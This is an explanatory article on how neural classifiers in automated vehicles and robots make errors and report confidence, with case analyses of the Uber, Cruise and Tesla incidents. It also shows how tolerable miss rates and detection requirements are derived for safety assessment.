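# Reliability of neural classifiers used near people in automated vehicles and robots

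## What a neural classifier decides and what its confidence score means

A neural classifier is a computer model that assigns an input, such as part of a camera image, to one of a fixed set of classes, for example pedestrian, cyclist, car or traffic sign. Engineers don't write its rules by hand. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, and train it by adjusting those numbers until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Automated cars, delivery robots and some factory robots use such classifiers, usually as part of a detector, a model that finds the objects in an image or scan, draws a box round each and classifies what is in the box. The network also gives its chosen class a confidence score between 0 and 1. The machine then brakes, turns or carries on within a fraction of a second, sometimes with a person a few metres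 away. That person's safety can depend on how often the classifier is wrong and on whether its confidence score is lower when it is wrong.

### From camera frame to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h, about 11 metres a second, when someone steps off the kerb ahead and a camera records the scene in a single frame. *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey by Stratil, Fent and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich, describes how the conventional design processes that frame. The detector draws a box round the person and gives it a class. A tracker matches the box to boxes from earlier frames, gives it a lasting identity and calculates speed and direction from the changes in position. A predictor then estimates where the person will be over the next several seconds (*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). The planner picks a path and speed that avoid the predicted positions,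 and the control layer converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Errors at one stage affect the stages after it. If the detector misses the person in every second frame, the tracker has fewer positions from which to compute a speed. If the classifier labels the person a "signpost", the predictor may forecast no movement, and the car keeps its speed.

Commercial systems no longer separate the stages as sharply. Developers once built separate modules to find pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has moved to fewer, larger models, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Its cars combine cameras, which pick up signs and colours, with lidar, which measures shape and distance by laser, and radar, which tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Waymo's *Demonstrably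 Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses data from the three sensors into objects, another that forecasts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's path, and a separate onboard layer that checks the path. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), with end-to-end networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a network must still respond differently to a child and a plastic bag, but it need not produce a labelled box that an engineer could inspect.

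A robot that shares a floor with workers runs a shorter version of the same chain. A camera above a robot arm covers the bench, a classifier separates hands from workpieces, tracking gives the distance and closing speed of the nearest hand, and the controller slows and then stops the arm as the gap shrinks. On a mobile robot, the class may determine how much room the robot leaves, since a person may step sideways and a stack of boxes will not. Many such machines also carry a simple scanner that stops them for anything inside a set distance. The classifier becomes critical to safety when designers want the machine to keep working close to objects and give way only to people.

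### How raw scores become confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number for each class, called a logit. It can be negative or positive and of any size. The softmax formula turns the logits into confidence scores:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, $K$ is the number of classes and $e$ is about 2.718. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. For example, a classifier with the classes pedestrian, cyclist and car might produce logits of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 58.32. Dividing each by that total gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the output is "pedestrian" with a confidence score of 0.94.

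The confidence score depends only on the gaps between the logits. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 are each ten lower but have the same gaps, so they also give 0.94. If a logit is, loosely, the strength of the evidence for a class, then the lower set describes an object with little evidence for any class, but the score does not reflect this. The formula divides all of the confidence among the listed classes, and "none of these" is not one of them. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls this the closed-world assumption. A mattress that has fallen off a lorry is therefore classified as some mixture of pedestrian, cyclist and car. A score of 0.94 means only that, if the object is one of these three, the network scores pedestrian far above the other two.

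*Open Set Wireless Signal Classification* (2023), a paper on radio signals, notes that a classifier's scores should add up to 1 only if its classes cover every possibility. It instead uses the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which scores each class separately. With logits of −6, −9 and −10, a network built that way would give every class a score below 0.003, and software could report "unknown". This works only if unfamiliar objects produce low logits, which they often do not.

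A detector can also draw no box. Designers train it to find the listed classes and ignore everything else, and software discards every box whose score falls below a threshold. An object outside the list then either gets a known label or goes undetected, as Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues explain in *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025). They examined a standard test that uses images of such objects, in which one detector trained on driving images produced no box above the threshold for 59% of the pictures in one set. Those pictures came from general photograph collections, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in traffic, but it shows that a detector can often miss unfamiliar objects. Some researchers add an "unknown" class during training, but finding examples for it is difficult because no collection can cover everything outside the listed classes. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) still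 describes traffic detectors as limited to the categories in their training data.

Even for a familiar object, a score of 0.94 means a 94% chance of being right only if the classifier is calibrated, that is, if 94% of all answers at that score are correct. Training works against calibration. Each training label puts the whole probability on one class, as Aravantinos and Schlicht point out in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, so training keeps pushing scores towards 1. Raising the first logit in the example from 4 to 8 lifts the score from 0.936 to 0.999. By the usual training measure, this is an improvement, although the answer was already right. Engineers can use calibration methods after training to correct much of this.

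### Misses and false alarms

A detector can fail to report an object that is there (a miss, or false negative) or report one that is not (a false alarm, or false positive). It can also find an object but give it the wrong class, size or position. Aravantinos and Schlicht, who worked in the German car industry, want engineers to list such faults by their consequences, so that a missed pedestrian is listed separately from a missed bicycle, and a pedestrian mistaken for a car separately from a car mistaken for a pedestrian.

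When a classifier misses a pedestrian, the planner receives no pedestrian to brake for. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark, varying its clothes and the street lighting over 167 runs. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all when the dummy wore black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, which help human drivers recognise a walking person. The cause is unclear, but Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline that the systems respond to. The percentages are a poor guide to city streets in general because the study tested only three models in deliberately awkward conditions, but the result for reflective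 strips is relevant to road workers, who wear similar ones.

False alarms can also injure people, because the machine brakes hard for nothing and the vehicle behind runs into it. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers about 250,000 Daimler trucks whose emergency brakes may come on with nothing apparent ahead. Of the 347 reports, 24 involve a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of these events were very short and reduced speed by five miles an hour. NHTSA does not say in the document whether a neural network was at fault. In *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), NHTSA concluded that hard braking by Zoox's automated cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which involved injuries. Zoox attributed the braking to over-caution and to collisions that its software had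 wrongly anticipated, so the mistake may have been in prediction or planning rather than detection.

Needless braking does not always cause a collision. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year inquiry into Teslas that slowed for no visible reason, typically by 10 to 20 miles an hour over one to three seconds. The regulator identified no collisions among the some 25,900 vehicles covered by owners' complaints and company records. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown, but a car with nobody at the wheel has no driver to do this.

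Lowering a detector's threshold reduces misses but increases false detections. Suppose a half-hidden pedestrian gets a score of 0.45. A threshold of 0.5 discards the box, so the detector misses the pedestrian. A threshold of 0.3 keeps it, along with more shadows and reflections. According to Montoya and colleagues, the usual choice is the threshold with the best average result on a test set, which doesn't account for who gets hurt.

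### Doubt from a poor view and doubt from lack of training

A network can give the same scores for two different reasons. Suppose it gives 0.50 to pedestrian and 0.45 to cyclist. The figure may be 80 metres away in rain and cover only a few dozen pixels, which fit either class. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes to causes such as sensor noise, limited range and low resolution. Alternatively, the person may be in clear view but riding a recumbent tricycle, and the training images included none. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little data or data with too little variety.

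More training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) suggests that one could define the two kinds by what reduces them, with more examples reducing epistemic uncertainty and more measurements of each example reducing aleatoric uncertainty. Training on a million more photographs of grey figures in the rain will not make the next figure clearer, but a lidar reading or waiting until the car is closer might. However, adding a sensor can increase the network's epistemic uncertainty because it then has more inputs to learn from.

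The two kinds of uncertainty are not always easy to separate. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites recent doubts about whether they can be cleanly separated in large networks, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) holds that the distinction is not crucial when the aim is a single estimate of risk, since both kinds contribute to it. The distinction is more useful to an engineer who has to choose between collecting more images and buying a better camera.

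### Why accuracy is not enough near people

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, with every answer counted equally. If one box in a thousand holds a pedestrian, a classifier that never outputs "pedestrian" can still be 99.9% accurate. Engineers measure accuracy afterwards by comparing answers with labels, but on the road there are no labels and no time for a person to supply them. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said of an object that appears from behind a parked car, "Milliseconds really matter." At 40 km/h, a car covers more than five metres in half a second.

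The machine can therefore protect people only from errors that produce some sign at the time, such as a low score or a disagreement between camera and lidar. For example, two cars might use classifiers that are each wrong 100 times in 10,000 answers, and slow down whenever the score falls below 0.7. If 90 of the wrong answers score below 0.7 in the first car but only ten do in the second, the first car slows down for nine times as many errors, although both classifiers are 99% accurate. Safety engineers call the share of faults that a mechanism catches its diagnostic coverage, which is 90% in the first car and 10% in the second. Aravantinos and Schlicht propose measuring uncertainty estimates in this way.

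*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) describes a student racing car that slows down when its classifier's uncertainty is high. The car drives on a track marked with cones, a far simpler setting than a street. The classifier sorts the track ahead into seven classes, from straight to hard right. An ordinary network classified 68% of the test images correctly, and a network that can divide its confidence among sets of classes classified 76% correctly. The second network's uncertainty rose clearly above its usual level on images of fallen or scattered cones, which were not in its training data.

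When a detector draws no box around a person, it also produces no confidence score that could flag the error. A later check that uses the same list of objects will approve a path straight through that person. Only other evidence, such as a lidar return from the same spot, can reveal the miss.

### Reliability and trustworthiness

Reliability is how often the classifier is right in stated conditions, and the figure means little without them. The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in an earlier night test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the US body behind Kidd and Spivey's study. The dummies in that test wear black shirts and blue trousers, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). The rating and the study's result can both be right because the conditions were different. For the same reason, designers state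 an operating domain, which is the places, speeds, weather and light in which a system is meant to work. Standards call it the operational design domain.

A classifier is trustworthy if other people, such as an assessor, a regulator or someone at a crossing, have good grounds to rely on it. It might be right 99.99% of the time and still not be trustworthy, because the company ran too few tests or did not share them. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time may deserve trust for a limited job if tests have established that error rate, its confidence scores fall when it is wrong, and the machine can slow down in time.

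Part of the argument over end-to-end driving is about how hard these systems are to understand and verify. Waymo, which has an interest in defending its own competing design, holds that a network that maps pixels directly to steering is too hard to understand when it fails. It told Axios that such systems alone do not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Stratil and colleagues, who do not sell robotaxis, also report that end-to-end systems are hard to verify, but they add that the older modular chain loses useful context between its stages.

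Good evidence about a classifier is not enough to show that the vehicle is safe. Safety is a property of the entire car, and Aravantinos and Schlicht consider it a common misconception among machine-learning researchers that a neural network can be made safe by itself. How reliable the classifier has to be depends on how the rest of the car responds to a wrong classification.

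## Tracing accidents back to the classifier

To find out whether a classifier caused an accident, an investigator works backwards from the collision, checking what the brakes and steering did, what the planner commanded, which path the predictor forecast, which label that forecast used, and what the sensors returned. At each stage the investigator asks whether the output was wrong and whether a correct output would have changed what happened next. A label, right or wrong, has no effect if later stages ignore it. Few accidents have public records detailed enough for this analysis, but two fatal or near-fatal collisions in the United States do.

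### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 72 km/h under automated control, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table below condenses the timeline in the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

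| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Not moving, or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
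| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and lidar tracked her from then on, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Her successive positions were enough to show that she was moving across the road, whatever her label. However, Uber's software ignored an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, so after each change it had no movement from which to forecast a path and used a typical goal for the new label instead. It normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane, and it treated an object labelled "other", which had no goal, as stationary. The wrong labels therefore led to wrong forecasts, and each label change made the software ignore the earlier positions that could have corrected them.

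The right label might not have been enough either. Uber's software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still forecast a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if the label stayed "pedestrian" from one moment to the next. Uber's operators told NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

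If an object's label changes from vehicle to unknown and back to vehicle, the classifier can't identify it, and the software had this information more than four seconds before impact. The NTSB's table lists the labels without the network's confidence scores, so how high each score was is unclear. The label could have changed because two classes scored close to 0.5 and alternated as the higher one, or because the network gave 0.95 to one class and then 0.95 to another. A check on the sequence of labels would have detected a problem in both cases, but a check on the score alone would have missed the second.

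Suppose the designers had told the car to slow down for any object whose label changed twice within two seconds. The second change came 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 80 metres away and moving at 20 metres a second. Stopping from speed $v$ within distance $d$ takes a steady deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

which here is 400/160, or 2.5 m/s², an ordinary stop. By 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software first recognised an emergency, the car was only about 22 metres away and the same formula gives about 8.5 m/s². Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s². Such a rule would also slow the car for bushes and rubbish bins that the classifier found hard to label, and Uber was already worried about braking for nothing.

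That worry shaped how the software responded in the last 1.2 seconds. When it recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator that the delay had begun. After that second, it would brake as hard as the cap allowed only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. In Tempe, braking within the cap could no longer prevent the collision, so the car never braked hard and hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

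Uber had also let braking build up by no more than 5 m/s² per second, so reaching the cap took 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. After the crash, the company raised this limit to 20 m/s² per second, removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even if that could only make the impact less severe. Under those rules, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to a little under 40 km/h, ignoring any lag in the sensors and brakes. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after the change, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h, so this is weak evidence about a car travelling at 72 km/h.

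The car had also lost Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. The braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber also ran a simulation, using its software from September 2018, which labelled her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. But Uber had also changed the path forecasts and braking rules by then, so the result does not show how much the better label contributed.

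The NTSB named the operator, not the classifier, as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone from six seconds before impact until about one second before. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators. This ordering makes sense for a test vehicle, because everyone involved expected the software to make mistakes and the operator was there to catch them. In a car with no operator, the braking rules would be the only protection against the same sequence of labels.

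### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and then dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to look for the technical cause. It filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission after redacting large parts of Exponent's (Cruise, 2024).

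The classifier correctly labelled the woman a pedestrian from 38 seconds before the taxi hit her, and it kept that label while she crossed the taxi's lane against a "Do Not Walk" signal and stopped in the next lane. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there at about 35 km/h, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. She was on the Nissan's bonnet and roof for most of the next two seconds, and the taxi began to track her only intermittently. The classifier last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the taxi hit her. The taxi braked without needing a label, because its software detected that something occupied the space ahead. But the software commanded braking only a quarter of a second before impact, and the taxi had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it hit her.

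Another part of the software then used the object's last tracked position to work out which side of the taxi had been hit. Just before impact, the lidar sensors that supplied this position detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software classified the collision as a side impact, although the taxi had hit her head-on and its left front wheel had run over her. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the taxi was programmed to pull over out of traffic. It stopped 1.78 seconds after impact, moved off again at 1.83 seconds and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 12 km/h.

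Exponent concluded that the false side-impact finding was the root cause of the dragging. The flickering pedestrian label was not a factor, because Cruise's post-collision rules treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. Cruise had allowed for doubt about what the taxi had hit but not about where the person was. An error in the mapped edge of the outermost lane also contributed, because the taxi was already in that lane and should have had no reason to move.

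A check unrelated to recognising people ended the dragging. The left rear wheel was no longer turning in step with the others, and 5.8 seconds after impact the software treated this as a fault and stopped the taxi.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a harsher assessment from the same two reports. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) advises readers to assume that both reports present the most favourable picture possible for Cruise. He disagrees with the company partly about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the woman. Cruise wrote in its summary of the findings that the taxi "unavoidably struck her". Exponent had written only that the collision "may not have been avoidable", and calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact.

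Koopman takes that figure as proof that the taxi had enough time. This overstates the case, because she landed in the lane at that moment, 0.78 seconds before impact, and the software would have had to react instantly. The case against Cruise is stronger if the time is counted from the Nissan's collision with her. The taxi's camera recorded that collision 2.9 seconds before the taxi's own, so by Exponent's calculation the taxi could have waited 2.1 seconds after the first collision before braking and still have stopped short of her. The taxi's software had forecast paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision 4.8 seconds before the taxi's impact. It compared each path with the taxi's own but did not consider that the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide with each other.

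Koopman also criticises the taxi's acceleration from about 9 to 22 km/h in 2.6 seconds while the woman was still crossing its lane. The predictor had calculated that she would be out of the way by the time the taxi arrived. That forecast was correct, but accelerating left the taxi with less time and distance when it needed them moments later. California law also requires drivers to reduce speed for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

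Koopman's most useful point for a designer is that the taxi should not have moved again after the impact without permission from Cruise's remote staff. The software had tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute and lost her right next to the taxi, which then hit an object the software could not identify. The remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already dragging her by then. Waiting for them would have blocked a lane for a few seconds. Exponent largely agrees with Koopman on this part of the accident. It found that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

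NHTSA investigated whether Cruise's vehicles were cautious enough around pedestrians. Cruise responded with a recall that covered only what the vehicles did after a collision. NHTSA closed the investigation in *Automated Driving System* (2025), noting that Cruise had ceased operations, and made no finding on whether the vehicles had been cautious enough.

### Goseong, November 2023

The first account of an accident often leaves out what an investigator most needs. Cruise showed journalists a video that ended just before the taxi hit the woman, and kept using it after its managers knew the taxi had dragged her. Anyone who saw only that video would have blamed the Nissan's driver and had no reason to ask about the taxi's software.

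A death in South Korea the following month shows that early attributions can be unreliable. An industrial robot that handled boxes crushed a worker in Goseong. Journalists first reported that the robot had mistaken him for a box, which would make this a fatal classification error, but the police later said that early evidence pointed more to human error.

Neither explanation is a technical finding. A robot can mistake a person for a box only if it has some means of telling them apart, and many simple handling machines have none. They grip whatever sets off a sensor at the pick-up point. "Human error" is also an incomplete explanation, because a worker's mistake is fatal only if the robot can move with enough force while he is within reach. To settle the question, an investigator would need the sensor log, the control program and the state of the guards and cut-off switches at the time. Without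 that evidence, the death should not count as a classifier failure in accident statistics, and it does not show that the robot's safeguards were adequate.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns a different kind of error, in which the software fails to detect that its camera view has degraded. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar from the system and relying on cameras alone. It also added software then to detect when glare, fog or dust had degraded the camera view and to warn the driver. This software is a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the main system during use and signals when that system should not be trusted.

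NHTSA opened its inquiry in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In some of them, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Since a missed vehicle has no confidence score, only a warning about the cameras could have alerted the driver.

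A warning just before impact is of little use to a driver. In its work for Cruise, Exponent cites research in which drivers took two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. At 100 km/h, a car covers 56 to 83 metres in that time.

Tesla started work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labelling that had kept it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes these gaps could have led to under-reporting.

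On 18 March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage of investigation. In the opening document, NHTSA (2026) estimated that 3.2 million vehicles were involved, up from 2.4 million. In the latest public step, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with a reply due by 12 August. The letter still refers to an "alleged defect", so NHTSA has not yet made an official finding against the system over the nine crashes.

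The questions in the letter are a good guide to what an assessor should ask about any monitor of this kind. NHTSA asks what confidence level triggers each alert, and how many poor-visibility conditions the monitor caught, missed and reported wrongly in tests. It asks how many training examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Finally, it asks about changes Tesla made to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they increased the number of misses. Uber had faced the same trade-off when it chose to delay braking for a second.

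### Wrong labels, ignored doubt and bad rules

| Case | Wrong output | Sign of doubt | Rule that acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Vehicle, other and bicycle, never pedestrian | Label kept changing for over four seconds | Dropped her movement history at each change and delayed braking |
| San Francisco | Side impact instead of frontal | Tracked pedestrian disappeared beside the taxi | Pulled over at once after a side impact |
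| Tesla | In some crashes, vehicle ahead lost or never detected | Glare, fog or dust in the camera view | Warned the driver late or not at all, according to NHTSA |
| Goseong | Not established | Not known | Not known |

Of these accidents, the one in San Francisco comes closest to a confident wrong label. The software classified the collision as a side impact from a view of a single leg, and the taxi acted on that label within a twentieth of a second of stopping. In Tempe, the main problem was that the system did not act on the classifier's uncertainty, and Uber's braking rules then removed most of the remaining chance to slow down. In the Tesla crashes, the component meant to detect uncertainty appears to have failed, though the investigation is still open.

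None of the public records include the confidence scores behind these outputs, so it is impossible to say whether better calibrated scores would have prevented any of the collisions. In Tempe, they could have helped only if Uber had also written a rule that used them. To determine after an accident whether better scores would have prevented it, a developer needs to have recorded the scores for every class in every frame, along with the label the software chose.

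## Setting the error limits and the data to meet them

Every classifier will sometimes be wrong, so somebody has to decide before release how often it may be wrong, in which ways and about whom. These limits should depend on the harm errors can cause. If a developer sets them at whatever the current network achieves, an assessor can't tell from them whether the car is safe.

### From a hazard to a tolerable miss rate

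The engineer first lists the hazards, which are things the vehicle could do that would hurt someone. For a pedestrian detector, these include driving into a person the detector missed, braking too late for a person it detected late, and braking hard for a shadow when a lorry is close behind. The engineer then rates each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability under ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in car electronics, as Salako and Muhammad explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters. Controllability, from C0 to C3, measures how hard it is for the driver or anyone else to prevent the harm.

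A missed pedestrian in city traffic would rate S3 for severity and E4 for exposure. In a car with a driver, controllability might be C2, because an attentive driver often brakes in time, but with nobody at the wheel it is C3. The driverless car's three ratings add up to 10, which puts the hazard at level D, the strictest of four. A total of 9 gives level C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the software, but it does not set a permissible miss rate for a neural network. ISO 26262 contains hourly limits, such as one failure in 100 million hours at level D, but these cover random hardware failures, and a network can mistake a child for a bollard even when its hardware works perfectly. The developer has to derive the permissible miss rate separately. The table below shows the derivation for an imaginary city car, using invented figures.

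| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Collisions with pedestrians that the developer will tolerate because of misses | 1 in 10 million hours |
| Pedestrians who cross the car's path | 5 an hour |
| Share of misses that end in a collision | 1 in 10 |
| Tolerable misses by the whole car | 1 in 5 million crossings |
| Share of the camera's misses that the lidar also misses | 1 in 1,000 |
| Tolerable misses by the camera's classifier | 1 in 5,000 crossings |

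In ten million hours, the car encounters 50 million pedestrian crossings. One miss in ten ends in a collision, so a limit of one collision in that time allows the car ten misses, or one in 5 million crossings. If the camera and lidar failed for unrelated reasons, the lidar would allow the classifier a miss rate a thousand times higher, or one in 5,000. But fog degrades both sensors. If half of the camera's misses happen in fog, and the lidar also misses one in ten of those pedestrians, then the lidar fails to detect about one in 20 of all the pedestrians the camera misses. The classifier may then miss only one pedestrian in 250,000.

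The unit of counting also matters. Salako and Muhammad count one event each time the software makes a decision, rather than each camera or lidar sample. They count separately for each set of conditions, such as dry city streets by day at 10 to 15 metres a second, and record misses and false alarms separately. In their invented log, 50,000 decisions include two misses and two false alarms. If the log recorded only "four errors", an assessor could not tell whether all four were misses. Salako and Muhammad found that even assessors who try to use such coarse data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

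### The stop-sign example

The next step is to turn a limit per encounter into a limit per camera frame. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), produced for the British Standards Institution, works through this for an automated vehicle that finds traffic signs with a camera on UK roads. Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, without giving the number, and considers how many signs the vehicle will meet, how many frames the planner needs and how much room the vehicle needs to stop. The resulting requirements are that the classifier must correctly detect a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres, rarely report one that isn't there, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Position matters because a sign on a motorway exit does not apply to traffic that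 stays on the motorway.

Eighty metres is a sensible distance because a car that takes one second to respond and then brakes at a comfortable 2.5 m/s² can stop within it from about 64 km/h.

The 95% is harder to justify. Suppose the developer tolerates one missed sign in 100,000 miles and the car meets 50 signs every 1,000 miles. It then meets 5,000 signs in that distance and may miss one of them. Suppose also that the camera takes ten frames of each sign. If every frame has a 5% chance of a miss, regardless of the other frames, the chance of missing the sign in all ten is

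$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}$$

or one sign in ten trillion. On the same assumption, even a classifier that missed 42% of frames would stay within the limit. A planner will probably want more than one detection before it acts, though. If it needs seven frames out of ten, the chance of falling short rises to about one in 1,000, which is five times the limit.

Errors in successive frames are rarely independent, because whatever causes an error in one frame, such as a branch in front of a sign, is usually in the next frame too. For example, a classifier might find 19 of 20 signs in every frame but never find the twentieth, which is faded. It is right in 95% of frames and so meets the requirement, but it misses one sign in 20, which is 250 times as many as the developer can tolerate. A classifier with independent errors could have the same 95% accuracy per frame, so that figure cannot distinguish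 between the two.

A requirement on the share of correct frames can also allow late detections. If one sign in ten goes undetected until the car is 40 metres away, the classifier still gets 95% of frames right at a steady speed. From 64 km/h, the car would then have to brake at about 7 m/s², which was Uber's limit for emergency braking. A better requirement would limit the share of signs that the classifier has not confirmed by a stated distance, and the number of frames it misses in a row. SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system for pedestrians, has a limit of this kind for sequences of five frames.

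The limit on false detections is ambiguous. Hawkins writes that where no sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the classifier must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames. At ten frames a second, it could still report a phantom sign about every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour. If the errors were independent, a planner that required three such frames in a row would react only about once in 28 hours. But an advertisement with a red octagon on it can cause false detections in many consecutive frames.

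The sentence could also mean that the classifier must not report a phantom sign with a confidence score above 0.99. Under that reading, it could report any number of phantom signs at 0.98, and the protection would depend on whether the scores are calibrated. A developer and an assessor who read the sentence differently would run different tests, and both could report a pass.

### What an average precision of 0.90 permits

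Hawkins next combines the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, and requires at least 0.90. To calculate it, a tester first decides which predicted boxes are correct, usually by intersection over union, the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap, and many tests count a box as correct at 0.5 or above.

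The tester then sorts the detector's boxes by confidence score and works down from the highest. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

where $p(r)$ is the precision at recall $r$. The mean of this figure over all classes is the mean average precision.

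Two different detectors can have the same combined score of 0.90. One never finds more than nine signs in ten but raises no false alarms, so its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and 0 after that. The other finds every sign, but one in ten of its boxes is a false alarm at every confidence level. The first detector passes on the combined score even though it fails the 95% requirement from which Hawkins derived that score.

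Averaging over classes can hide poor performance on a single class. If 42 classes of sign each score 0.92 and stop signs score 0.06, the mean is still 0.90. Hawkins avoids this by applying the limit to stop signs alone.

Overlap between boxes is also a poor measure of position error in metres. A box that is 10% too wide and 10% too tall has an intersection over union of 0.83, which most tests would accept. But if the software estimates distance from the sign's apparent size, it will place a sign 80 metres away at 73 metres, an error about six times the permitted 1.2 metres. Hawkins recognises this problem and requires the developer to calculate distances from the images and check them against the score. A combined score is useful for ranking candidate networks during development, but an assessor deciding whether to accept one for use needs the misses per sign, false alarms per hour and position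 errors separately, all at the confidence threshold that the car will use.

### Whether the images cover the conditions

The classifier must reach 0.90 in all the conditions that Hawkins lists. There are four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$$

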